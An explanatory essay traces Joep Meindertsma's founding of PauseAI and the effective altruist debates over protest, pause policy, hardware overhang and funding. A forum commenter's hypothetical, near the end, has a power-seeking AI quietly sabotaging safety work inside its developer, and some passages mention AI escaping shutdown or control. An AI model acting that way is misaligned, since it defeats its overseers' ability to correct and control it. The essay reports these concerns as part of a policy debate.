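# Joep Meindertsma, effective altruism and the AI safety establishment

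## How a reader of AI safety arguments became a protester, to mid-2023

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded PauseAI, an international protest group, in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI wants governments to agree by treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely. Its main concern is existential risk, the possibility that an AI more capable than people escapes human control and causes human extinction. By the time Meindertsma took up this concern, researchers, policy advisers and donors had already spent about a decade on it, and very few of them had ever held a protest.

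### The field and its inside strategy

Many people in that field belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They argue about strategy on two public forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Readers there vote posts up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, roughly indicates how welcome a proposal is. Here, "the AI safety establishment" means the research institutes, policy groups, company safety teams and large funders that make up most of the field. Its largest EA-linked funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

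The establishment preferred an inside strategy of seeking influence through research, jobs in AI companies or government, and private advice to decision-makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this money created a pipeline of staff for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Reputation was part of the motive, because the field was small and its central claim sounded like science fiction. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), people in the field worried that others would not take them seriously, and this made them cautious about campaigning.

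Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the approach with the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI, which brought in transparency rules, and with the technical recruits who joined Britain's AI Security Institute. The approach had much less effect on public opinion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

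### From databases to PauseAI

Meindertsma came from outside effective altruism and the AI safety establishment. He co-founded Argu, an open-source platform meant to involve citizens in political decisions, and ran Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. He first grew worried about AI after reading *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. For about seven years the worry stayed theoretical. He told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024) that he had seen AI safety as an "abstract, but very interesting topic" that would not matter in his lifetime and was for someone else to fix.

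OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 led Meindertsma to believe that an AI catastrophe could come soon and reach his own family and friends. For about two months he cried every few days, and he later compared the period to the grief that follows a diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the labs carried on. Meindertsma put his job on hold because, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, he could not ignore the risk any longer. In *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, a Euronews report, Khatsenkova (2023) quoted him as seeing "a real chance that in the next couple of months"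 someone would invent a superintelligent machine and so end humanity as we know it. Nobody did, and he had spoken of a chance rather than made a forecast, but the remark explains why he would not wait for a research programme to mature.

### What PauseAI asked for

The institute had addressed the labs first and wanted governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs failed to act quickly. PauseAI appealed directly to governments and set no end date for the pause. "We can't just ask nicely for companies to stop," Meindertsma told Khatsenkova, because competition would keep each of them going, and countries compete in the same way. He therefore wanted one government to call an international summit where countries could all agree to stop together.

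He set out the mechanics in a mid-2023 article with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch-led nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about extinction risks. In the article, which also appeared on the EA Forum, they proposed that governments prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Regulators would judge this by how much computation a training run needs, and would correct the figure as algorithms grow more efficient. They thought enforcement was realistic because only large companies and data centres can train such models. In the longer run, they wanted rules to keep new consumer hardware from being useful for large-scale training.

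In the article, Meindertsma and Barten wrote that the United States and Britain, home to the leading labs, could each bring in a national pause at very short notice, with a treaty to follow at the summit Britain was planning for the autumn. This fits awkwardly with PauseAI's press release in May, in which the group had stressed that a national pause would be hard because no country wants to go first. The two positions are compatible if the United States and Britain have a big enough lead to stop briefly while others negotiate, but Meindertsma and Barten did not say this explicitly in the article.

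The harder problem was when to end a pause. PauseAI required that AI first be "provably safe", which Meindertsma defined for Clearer Thinking as a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as pursuing its own objective while nobody can shut it down. Greenberg pointed out that an AI able to find security holes in its owner's code can find them in anyone else's, so any system that is good at debugging would seem to fail the test. Meindertsma agreed. He had no idea how to build a provably safe system and did not know exactly how to define one. He argued instead that governments can lift a pause whenever they choose, but nobody can undo the creation of a superhuman AI.

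That is a decent argument for stopping, but it gives no criterion for resuming, and a developer could fairly reply that a pause on these terms may turn out to be a ban. Meindertsma wanted mathematicians and AI safety experts to write the standard, and democratic governments to decide when development could resume.

The article drew a fairly mild response on the EA Forum. One reader called it a reasonable summary of the case but objected to its comparison of superintelligence with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose moves we cannot predict although we can predict that we will lose. The reader argued that anyone can beat a top chess program that plays without its queen, so the smarter side can lose from a worse starting position. The reader was disputing how AI might overpower people and did not discuss the merits of protest.

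### Seven people in Brussels

PauseAI held its first public action on 23 May 2023 outside the Microsoft Innovation Center in Brussels. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) said it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic, another AI developer, to build the most powerful systems. The group directed its demand at governments, particularly the European Union, which it wanted to organise a summit. It also made a comparison that Meindertsma was still using two years later. It said that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI would end humanity at 10% or more, and asked who would board an aircraft if half its engineers thought it that likely to crash.

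Seven people turned up, by Meindertsma's count. He had told a journalist beforehand that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was going to speak there and that this was probably the first anti-AI protest in the world. The protesters talked to the journalist about AI safety for half an hour. Politico's article appeared the next day under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels". Its web address seems to contain an earlier headline about anti-AI protesters, "well five of them", descending on the city. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that Politico's was a very fair description of people who were "not professional protesters" and had simply become scared.

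He was counting on that sort of attention. He told Greenberg that protests bring journalists, whose coverage gets people talking about a subject they had not considered. By that measure the lunch-hour protest went well, since seven people drew an article in Politico. The group had nearly 300 members by mid-June, when Khatsenkova wrote about it.

### Others who were organising that spring

The claim to be first was doubtful, because an event page on the EA Forum had already advertised a protest under the PauseAI name outside Google DeepMind's London office on 19 May, four days before the one in Brussels. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people and promised to be "informative, inclusive and even humorous". On the weekend between the two dates, they planned to recruit outside EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, so people acting in PauseAI's name saw effective altruists as potential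 supporters from its first month. On the forum, two people marked themselves as going and two as maybe, and nobody commented.

Others wanted to go further. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, another EA Forum post, described AI as following the same path as climate change, in which researchers first sound a warning and determined followers then build movements around it.

The Campaign for AI Safety, which Nik Samoylov founded, worked on persuasion instead. Samoylov used surveys to test billboards and arguments for a moratorium, and ran a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. The campaign learned that the advertisement had to mention artificial intelligence several times, for listeners who tuned in halfway through. More than 160 people had joined a chat group called AGI Moratorium HQ (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the intellectual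 work people do). The campaign's account held $2,073.24. A supporter told the EA Forum that the time for debating mass outreach was over, since it was already happening. Another member found the statement hostile and feared that careless campaigners could do real harm to later efforts.

Readers of LessWrong were even less receptive. A software engineer from Portland, Oregon, also alarmed by GPT-4, asked them to help with a week-long picket of OpenAI's headquarters. The post fell to minus 30 karma, and a moderator removed a follow-up.

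### Knowing the risk and feeling it

Meindertsma had a psychological explanation for why people who believe that AI may kill everyone don't do more to stop it, based on his own experience over seven years. He told Clearer Thinking that a person can accept the risk intellectually without taking it seriously emotionally, and that the difference shows in whether they begin to live differently.

In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a LessWrong dialogue, Meindertsma and Igor Ivanov applied the idea to the AI safety field. Ivanov is a psychotherapist with clients in the field and also researches AI governance. Meindertsma suggested that the field selects for people who are "extremely good at compartmentalization". In his view, people can conclude that AI could end the world only if they can play with frightening hypotheticals without feeling bad. Those who can do this reach the conclusion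 first, and the same ability then keeps them calm about it. Meindertsma counted himself among them, and regretted having decided in those years not to work on safety.

He had a second explanation for everyone else. People accept a new idea easily if it fits what they already believe, and resist it if it would force them to change their behaviour. Accepting that AI threatens your life means having to act, but most people are neither lobbyists nor researchers and can think of nothing to do, so they reject the news. A movement should therefore give people something to do along with the warning. Meindertsma described PauseAI to Greenberg this way, as a source of hope for people who could now protest or write to their representatives.

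PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* extends the theme by listing reasons why the subject is hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. The page is unsigned. The writer admits in the first person to feeling stressed and anxious, and shares Meindertsma's interest in cognitive dissonance and his comparison with a fatal diagnosis, but that is not enough to attribute the text to him. The page's best evidence is Bengio's explanation that he recognised the danger so late because it is hard on the ego to accept that the work of decades might be very dangerous. But Bengio was talking about people who build AI, not safety researchers, who had accepted the danger long before.

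The theory is a weak explanation for the establishment's distance from protest. These people had acted on their concerns by changing careers and spending fortunes, and declined only to protest. Ivanov's experience is also evidence against the idea that most people in the field calmly compartmentalised, since most of his clients from it were anxious about extinction (though people who see a therapist are not a random sample).

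The replies to the Portland engineer are better evidence, because the people who wrote them were turning down a protest and explaining why. They feared that a picket would make OpenAI more stubborn, and preferred to work quietly with the company on testing its models. Some thought the plan was incompetent. The moderator who took down the second post seems to have felt the danger just as Meindertsma wanted people to feel it, calling it horrific that some people would risk destroying everything for everyone and finding the wish to fight back very understandable. But the moderator did not accept that this made the picket a good idea.

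Strategy may not fully explain the reluctance to protest either. In a later EA Forum thread, *Why hasn't there been any significant AI protest*, one member guessed that effective altruists prize intellectual rigour and find protest "simplistic, strident, and undignified". Another blamed the comfortable lives of engineers, who seldom need to protest. Such distaste is hard to tell apart from strategy, because people who dislike protest will readily find reasons why it doesn't work. PauseAI's page lists a similar motive, the fear of looking extremist, among the obstacles to speaking up. But a policy adviser with this fear may also be right that the minister would stop listening to them if they looked extremist.

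Meindertsma continued to explain disagreement psychologically. In July 2025 an interviewer raised the journalist Karen Hao's view that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. He countered with trends in what models can do and the speed of computer chips, but he also called the view naive and said that it "could be a form of coping", according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*. Ivanov had warned about this habit in the introduction to their dialogue, writing that he and Meindertsma were both "doomers", prone to notice the other camp's coping mechanisms, and that two sceptics could probably find plenty of delusions among the doomers.

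Meindertsma did not object to the inside strategy itself. When Greenberg listed policy work, influence on the labs and technical research as alternatives to a pause, he replied that all of them were valid and that there should be more of each. But he thought testing models before release was not enough, since a company could still create a dangerous system and lose control of it in its own data centre. He also thought safety researchers needed more time than the race would allow, and told Clearer Thinking that giving them that time was his primary reason for wanting a pause.

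## The case for protest put to effective altruists, October 2023 to spring 2024

Meindertsma wanted a pause mainly to give safety researchers more time. On 12 October 2023 he, Joseph Miller and Holly Elmore published *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023) on the EA Forum, where Meindertsma used the name joepio. The post listed what they saw as the crucial questions about a pause and about protesting for one, and left open whether more time would help the researchers. It was also an invitation to a protest nine days later, and the three admitted that they might not have achieved the unbiased view they were aiming for. Elmore had trained as an evolutionary biologist and worked at a think tank before she began organising protests in the San Francisco area.

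### Two lists of open questions

They separated the policy from the campaign because one can be good and the other bad. A pause might do harm, for example, while calls for a pause push companies to try harder on safety. Or a pause might help, while calls for it make companies hostile to anyone who worries about extinction.

They raised seven questions about the policy:

- Is the risk acceptable if AI development simply carries on?
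- How dangerous is hardware overhang, the computing power that would accumulate during a pause and could make progress abrupt once it ends?
- Do researchers need more capable models to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend?
- Can anyone halt research into better algorithms while still allowing alignment research?
- Is there a political body that could impose a pause, and a sensible rule for ending it?
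- Does open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, make an effective pause impossible?
- Taking all this together, is the extra time worth the cost?

Six more concerned protest:

- Will it polarise people over AI safety?
- Will it damage other safety work?
- How well does advocacy work in general?
- Are protesters better placed than insiders to expose "safety-washing", meaning rules that claim to make AI safer but leave the risk of extinction where it was?
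- Is protesting worth the time of people in the field, who may worry about what employers will think?
- Should people weigh the consequences of speaking out at all, or just say what they believe?

Only the question about present risk got a firm answer, which was "clearly" no. That answer is in the first person singular, though three people signed the post. When a reader, Siebe Rozendal, asked what "the default scenario" meant, Miller answered "I mean something like" a world with no pause and no other unlikely upheaval. He may well have drafted that passage, so the post's doubts are not reliable evidence of what Meindertsma thought.

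The post reached 136 karma, and the EA Newsletter linked to *The International PauseAI Protest* in its highlights of 2023. This was a much warmer reception than the Portland engineer's picket got that spring, when LessWrong readers voted it down to minus 30, although people may have been upvoting a good list of questions. The only comments were Rozendal's question, Miller's answer and an automatic summary. No comments by Meindertsma on either forum have surfaced from these months, though the EA Forum's *PauseAI* page lists him as a co-author of the October post.

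### Thirty or forty people in San Francisco

The protest took place on Saturday 21 October, eleven days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Miller and his co-authors had announced protests in seven countries. The day before the protest, Elmore's notice *TOMORROW* (2023) listed seven locations in six countries. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) announced protests in eight countries, having added Jerusalem and Berlin and dropped Boston. PauseAI wanted governments to forbid companies to build a superintelligence, with restrictions that apply before training starts, and it urged companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

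Meindertsma expressed none of the forum post's uncertainty in the press release. He said that "every single life is in danger" and that forecasters who in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055 now expected it, on average, in 2026.

An attendee of the San Francisco protest described it in a comment on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the LessWrong copy of Elmore's notice. Between 30 and 40 people came, and the attendee already knew roughly 80% of them from local effective altruist, alignment and rationalist circles (rationalists are the people around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately). Perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by noticed the protesters in two hours, and many seemed sympathetic. The attendee did not think PauseAI had yet sparked an independent protest movement.

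The organiser and the attendee then disagreed about how much the protest had cost. The organiser said about $2,000, not counting her own salary, and called that cheap. The attendee valued each protester's time at $100 an hour or more and got a total above $10,000. Another reader doubted that people would have spent the Saturday earning that money, and someone else who had gone said they would have paid to be there. Both figures were small by the standards of the field, but the attendee was counting hours of skilled work on AI safety, which effective altruists tend to regard as scarce.

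### Overhang, and who would keep going

Effective altruists had debated the policy a month earlier, beginning on the EA Forum on 16 September. Elmore also discussed the case for protest with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which the LessWrong user jacobjacob arranged.

The most technical objection was hardware overhang, which Lukas Gloor (2023) explained in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. Training runs are growing because developers spend more on them and because each dollar buys more computation. Once the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to, growth should slow, because it will depend mostly on computation getting cheaper. If a pause holds back spending while chips keep improving, developers can make up the difference in one jump when it ends, giving everyone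 else less warning. A participant in the September debate thought something similar would happen with software. During a six-month pause, companies would keep refining methods, collecting data and building infrastructure, and then put it all into one large model.

Gloor nevertheless favoured immediate limits on computing power. The simplest reply is to pause hardware as well. One LessWrong reader wanted to stop production of Nvidia's H100 chips and have governments buy back those already sold. The organiser of the San Francisco protest answered that she planned to campaign on hardware and that any limit on training would at least require tracking hardware. Pausing hardware would meet the objection but make the policy far more expensive. The consumer-hardware rules that Meindertsma had proposed with Barten would not have stopped data-centre chips from improving.

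Because PauseAI refused to set an end date, companies could not simply prepare for a known restart. But more hardware would accumulate the longer the pause lasted, and the pause might end in a way nobody had planned. Miller and colleagues thought the overhang might be worth risking if alignment research needed only time and dangerous AI was close. If researchers needed advanced models to study, however, they might make little progress during a pause and then run short of time when their work mattered most.

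Others worried that only some developers would stop. A commenter on Nora Belrose's post *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that a company or country halting alone would give the advantage to the least responsible developers. *We're not ready*, another forum post, describes how badly designed regulation could have the same effect, because cautious people would drop out of AI development while the less cautious raced ahead. Meindertsma had an answer to this, since he wanted a treaty. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, also backed a pause on large training runs through an agreement between countries and companies.

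David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, wrote that there is little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details. He wanted some immediate bans but could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, because he saw no clear criteria, no buy-in from the necessary parties and no reasonable way to monitor a pause. Belrose doubted that governments would ever manage a global pause and feared the consequences if they did, since the system for enforcing it could make a permanent global tyranny more likely.

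Belrose also put the burden of proof on people who want a pause, because societies do not pause most new technologies. Elmore wanted developers to have to show that their systems are safe before they proceed. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference, because someone who is unsure about everything on Miller's list will oppose a pause under Belrose's rule and support one under Elmore's.

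### What protest might cost the field

Even people who liked the policy could think protest was a bad way to get it. The LessWrong reader who argued this at greatest length called protest a "symmetric weapon", presumably meaning that it works as well for people who are wrong as for people who are right. The reader also argued that a movement's momentum makes it hard to change position if, say, faster AI development turns out to be safer. The reader added that crowds encourage us-and-them thinking, and that if AI safety became one political party's cause, the other might block it.

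Protesters could reply that most people already agreed with them. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) cited a British poll by YouGov and Control AI, a campaign group, in which 60% endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But one of the protest's defenders on LessWrong nearly conceded the objection by listing being "interesting and polarizing" among its strengths, arguing that people who mocked it online kept it in view. Another reader expected people who already go to protests to find the demand feeble and ask why PauseAI did not also want GPT-4 deleted. At this stage PauseAI did not fit neatly into any existing camp, which may have protected it from partisanship more than anything it did.

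There was some evidence that protest works, though not much. In the discussion of the EA Forum post *Protest movements: how effective are they*, its defenders cited five studies of voting behaviour, all of which found an effect in at least some cases. They put the odds of this happening by chance at 0.0003%, by multiplying together a 5% chance for each study, but the correct product is about 0.00003%. The calculation still overstates the evidence, because a study that looks at several cases has several chances to find an effect, and the defenders conceded that there was probably some publication bias. Evidence that protest moves some votes also doesn't tell us much about whether it can get governments to sign a treaty.

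The establishment had more to lose because it had access to labs and officials. If officials came to associate extinction risk with people in costumes outside parliament, they might stop listening to advisers who had spent years earning a hearing. One commenter on the Elmore–Miles dialogue doubted that the field could steer governments precisely, since it had always failed to, and argued that a crude push might be enough because there are many more ways to hinder AI than to speed it up. Another replied that insider policy efforts were "already bearing fruit" and allowed for more nuance than a public campaign could.

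PauseAI had a fair point about the limits of access. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, had already called a pause "premature" and said "hard controls" were not to be expected from the meeting. Since attendees had no prospect of winning a pause there, protests could hardly ruin their chances of getting one, though they could still hurt the chances of more modest rules. Protesters hoped to make those rules easier to pass by widening the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians and the public consider reasonable. Neither side could cite an example from AI policy to support its view.

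Elmore thought the biggest obstacle to advocacy was a more personal one, people's fear for their job prospects. She had no idea whether the fear was justified. Another participant in the conversation called this "straightforward cowardice" and thought the argument about keeping access sounded like an excuse made up afterwards.

Warning too early could also damage the field's reputation. A forum writer imagined a world in which dangerous AI takes more than ten years to arrive. In that world, the alarm of 2023 would look silly by 2028, and the public would have stopped listening by the time the real danger began. Meindertsma's press release ran this risk because it gave an average forecast of 2026.

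Yet silence can damage credibility too. Miller and his co-authors imagined a sceptic asking why researchers are not out on the street if they really think we are going to die. A LessWrong reader similarly argued that people who hear academic arguments about extinction but never see anybody angry or protesting will treat it as a remote problem. This resembles Meindertsma's distinction between accepting a risk and feeling it, but it is a better argument for protest because it concerns what outsiders can see rather than what safety researchers feel.

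### Slogans and the clean room

The objection closest to the rationalists' own values was that campaigning would make them worse at thinking. Miles had joined Elmore's protest against Meta in September 2023 with a sign reading "Careful Now", because he could think of little else he fully endorsed that would fit on a sign. He thought a given policy had at least a 20% chance of making things worse, and felt it would be almost dishonest to shout for it.

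He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors in a clean room, and politics to mud wrestling. He thought people who argue to win choose a persuasive phrase, forget why they chose it and end up believing it. They also tie their identity to a position, which makes their mistakes painful to notice. He did not trust himself to switch between reasoning carefully and arguing to win.

Elmore replied that a slogan gives up specificity but not truth. "Pause AI" leaves out how and for how long, but listeners still come away with the idea that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. A commenter on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* similarly argued that fine distinctions matter when drafting legislation but much less when building public pressure. Elmore also denied that she was drifting into an easy option. Protest was unpopular among her friends, and someone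 on Twitter had implied she was racist even for her simple demand at Meta that the company stop sharing its model weights (the files needed to run a model).

Miles partly came round to her view. He accepted that pausing was better than not pausing, but still could not tell whether campaigning for a pause would help. By the end he suspected that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was a failure by their own standards. He wanted somebody to take up advocacy, though he did not want to do it himself.

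Elmore said that a co-organiser of the October protest had told her he was surer about advocating a pause than about the pause itself, which creates a difficulty for her side. His position makes sense as strategy, and Miller and his co-authors introduced their questions about protest with the same possibility. But Miles was afraid of this too, that a person would ask the public for something because asking is useful. The forum post raised the problem in its question about weighing consequences and did not resolve it.

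### Meindertsma's own defence

Meindertsma does not seem to have had this trouble. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, published in April 2024, he defended the pause itself, relying heavily on his argument that a pause, unlike a superhuman AI, can be undone. A pause can be legally reversed, but lifting it would not restore the earlier situation if chips had improved in the meantime, and some moratoriums tend to last. A participant in the September debate had noted that it was unclear whether countries would ever lift their bans on human cloning. Meindertsma's comparison still favours stopping if the alternative is extinction, though a mistaken pause would do more harm than he allowed.

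He was more concrete about enforcement. He agreed with Greenberg that reckless developers would carry on if a pause were badly done, and that the threat of a fine would not stop them. Governments would have to make large training runs physically difficult. He thought they could, because Nvidia supplied nearly all the chips for training AI, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and TSMC depended on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments could track sales and keep powerful hardware away from anyone who ignored the pause. This answers much of Manheim's complaint about monitoring. It does less to address buy-in, since the governments that control the supply chain would first have to want a pause. The controls would also be less effective if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary machines.

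He also argued in more detail that testing before release, which President Biden's executive order had encouraged, was not enough. Hackers could steal an unreleased model, and Meta's Llama had already leaked. Tests miss some abilities, and others appear only later, when people connect a model to other software or give it a long-term memory, as they had with GPT-4. These are good reasons to distrust a single check at release, but weaker objections to testing throughout training, which he did not discuss.

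Meindertsma argued for pausing immediately, even though existing systems still had obvious limitations. He accepted that pausing too early would sacrifice useful inventions, but he put the chance that the next training run would produce a dangerous AI above 1% and considered that too high. He offered no calculation for the figure.

Meindertsma's ideas about what might follow a pause raise Belrose's worry again. He rejected the view, popular among people who want to accelerate AI, that everyone should have their own superintelligence, because somebody would use one to disable the others. He preferred a proposal from ControlAI to let a single organisation do all further frontier development. He conceded that this would involve a "huge amount of power centralization", but he would rather have that power under democratic control than held by OpenAI or DeepMind.

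Meindertsma could not define "provably safe", so Manheim's demand for clear criteria remained unmet. When Greenberg said that a flashlight is not provably safe either, since someone can hit you with it, Meindertsma suggested that perhaps an AI should at least be unable to escape human control.

Meindertsma also acknowledged that the protests were small. He recalled the largest as having perhaps 20 people, fewer than the attendee had counted in San Francisco. Journalists had covered the early ones because nobody else was doing anything like it, but later protests got almost no coverage, and he worried that the story would become boring. This was a more immediate problem for him than most of those raised on the forums, because his case for protesting depended on press coverage. PauseAI had begun to focus on recruitment instead, and about 800 people had joined its online chat server.

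## Funders, critics and rival protest groups, 2024 to 2025

To pay for PauseAI's turn towards recruitment, Meindertsma asked for money in 2024 on Manifund, a website where applicants and donors discuss grants in public. His appeal, *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, proposed paying local organisers €2,100 a year each, the most that Dutch law lets a volunteer receive tax-free. In return they would work eight hours a week, for about €5 an hour, and hold at least six events a year. He wanted €42,000, enough for twenty organisers.

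### Who paid

About 80% of PauseAI's funding came from individuals at the time. One of them, Greg Colbourn, made the appeal a success by giving $90,000, or $85,500 after fees. Manifund's records show a withdrawal of $93,574 in all. Colbourn gave the same amount to PauseAI US, the separate American organisation that Elmore founded. He was disappointed that the big AI safety funders still spent overwhelmingly on technical work, which he did not expect to succeed in time. Meindertsma replied, "Wow! You are too generous!" This thank-you is about all he seems to have written in public about any funder, and no comment by him on Open Philanthropy has surfaced.

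Smaller donors had reservations. Michael Dickens thought it too early to say whether PauseAI was doing a good job, but gave because he saw nobody else doing public advocacy. Michaël Trazzi noted that there had been few protests in 2024 and doubted that any had drawn 100 people to one place. Another commenter liked PauseAI's work in general but was unsure about "click-baity and somewhat misleading messages" from its French group. The appeal had already warned that unsupervised organisers might spread messages that "could poison the well".

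Institutional funding came later, and by April 2026 PauseAI's largest single funder was the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had inspired the group's name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI's new leaders, da Rui and Fournes, wrote in their 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, that the group had operated worldwide on less than $600,000 since 2023. It had presumably received somewhat more, since that figure covers only what it had spent and it still had a few months' money left.

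PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives the Dutch foundation's first bookkeeping period as February 2024 to the end of 2025, with a report due within six months of that. The period excludes money from 2023, before the foundation existed. Meindertsma chairs the foundation's unpaid board, and Barten, his co-author from 2023, is its secretary.

Elmore raised her money separately. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*, she recalled that she could quit her job because members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, sent her about $400 to $10,000 each. She also had a grant from Lightspeed. She later named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of work on extinction risk, as supporters. By late 2025 PauseAI US had three staff and a yearly budget of $440,000, which was large compared with what the international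 organisation had run on for three years.

So parts of the AI safety establishment did pay for protest. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, did not.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Elmore has given the only detailed account of a refusal, and she speaks for PauseAI US, not for Meindertsma's organisation. In late 2025 she wrote on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause as a policy or an advocacy cause. She said she now knew that it was serving Anthropic's interests and had lied to her to make her drop the subject. She did not say what the reasons were, whether she had made a formal application, or how she had reached that conclusion about its motives.

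Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, had written about such suspicions roughly a year earlier, without mentioning her. He said that outsiders cannot tell from a refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. His team often liked a project but thought another funder suited it better. Some groups were better off without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. Most of its AI money had gone to training people and to basic research, and comparatively little to campaigns for particular policies.

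That last point could explain a refusal to fund PauseAI US without reference to Anthropic. Muehlhauser also wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that groups his team supported often proposed rules that nearly all those companies opposed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that his organisation works for Anthropic. But if a refusal doesn't show why the funder made it, a rejected applicant can't check the official explanation either.

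A critic who argued with Muehlhauser at length suggested another motive. Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants for others to pay, chiefly the foundation Good Ventures. The critic thought Good Ventures had strong views about its reputation and was probably less willing than Open Philanthropy to support people who criticised it. A protest group could be refused money for that reason even if nobody wanted Anthropic to win. A colleague of Muehlhauser's, however, said that protesting was unlikely, on its own, to weigh much in decisions about training programmes. The colleague had turned down AI Safety Camp, whose leaders had joined protests by the more disruptive group Stop AI, and said those protests had played no part in that decision.

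Some forum members suspected that investments in AI companies put donors off funding a pause. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the SFF, has invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, yet the SFF is on Elmore's list of supporters. Tallinn leaves the grant decisions to others because of this conflict of interest, so his case doesn't fully test the suspicion. But a financial link to Anthropic evidently did not rule out support for a group that campaigns against the company.

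In another post, Muehlhauser called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and encouraged people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he thought public argument was a small part of the work. He wrote that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, the companies' own safety policies and a draft European code of practice, had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years.

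PauseAI's defenders could answer that such gains are easily lost. Transformer pointed out that the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's executive order and that the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. If Muehlhauser is right about political will, the inside strategy needed somebody to create that will, and his examples do not include anyone doing so.

### Wanting a pause but not PauseAI

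In March 2025 a computer science student asked on LessWrong why so many people who wanted to slow AI down did not endorse PauseAI. The student argued that either they should support it or it had a problem that somebody should fix. In a similar discussion on the EA Forum, someone asked directly for criticisms of the group. Many replies repeated the 2023 objections about timing, feasibility and lost access. Others criticised PauseAI's detailed proposals, name or behaviour, and people who shared one of these complaints often rejected another.

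The most specific complaint was about numbers on PauseAI's website. One proposal required approval for training runs of models above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The critic said they could train a model that big themselves. Another proposal banned models likely to score more than 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unless developers could guarantee their safety. GPT-4 scored about that in 2023, and by 2025 plenty of models had scored higher without doing any harm. The student replied that the page was probably out of date and that the intention was to keep existing AI and regulate anything stronger.

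This reading is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. Meindertsma and Barten's limit on computing power would have tightened over time, whereas the student was defending one that rises whenever companies release a better model. A campaign that keeps accepting the latest models isn't pausing much, but insisting on the 2023 level means having to explain why models in everyday use should never have existed.

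Another objector expected a pause to drive AI into secret military research. Private companies would stop, armed forces would take the lead within about three years, and no treaty could then restrain them. Someone else said they would be overjoyed to see research go underground. Each breakthrough builds on earlier ones, so small teams that can't publish, recruit openly or sell anything would advance much more slowly than thousands of researchers reading one another's papers. This argument holds for isolated teams but is less convincing for a defence ministry with a large budget and its own staff.

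One participant doubted that PauseAI would get the crisis it was waiting for. A movement can prepare for a frightening accident and push for a pause after it happens. But an AI that wanted power might do better to quietly sabotage safety work inside the company that built it, and the public would see nothing alarming until it was too late. On this view, PauseAI is useful only if AI is both hard to control and clumsy enough to get caught. The objection does not apply to Meindertsma's position, since he wanted governments to pause AI development before any accident.

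### Did PauseAI want companies to stop alone?

Two critics on LessWrong opposed unilateral pauses, in which one company or country stops while its rivals continue. One said that PauseAI advocated such pauses. The other thought it would be bad for relatively responsible developers to stop alone, and probably bad for the United States to halt its own companies without slowing foreign ones.

A defender of PauseAI replied that this position requires four beliefs: that alignment is basically easy, that foreign developers don't care about safety, that they would catch up quickly, and that they would not slow down in response. The defender found only the third at all plausible. The critic denied needing all four and called the defender's reasoning superficial. The defender had also built a quick numerical model in which racing destroyed about half of the future's expected value, but the model compared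 racing with not racing. The critic pointed out that declining to race is different from stopping indefinitely while other countries continue.

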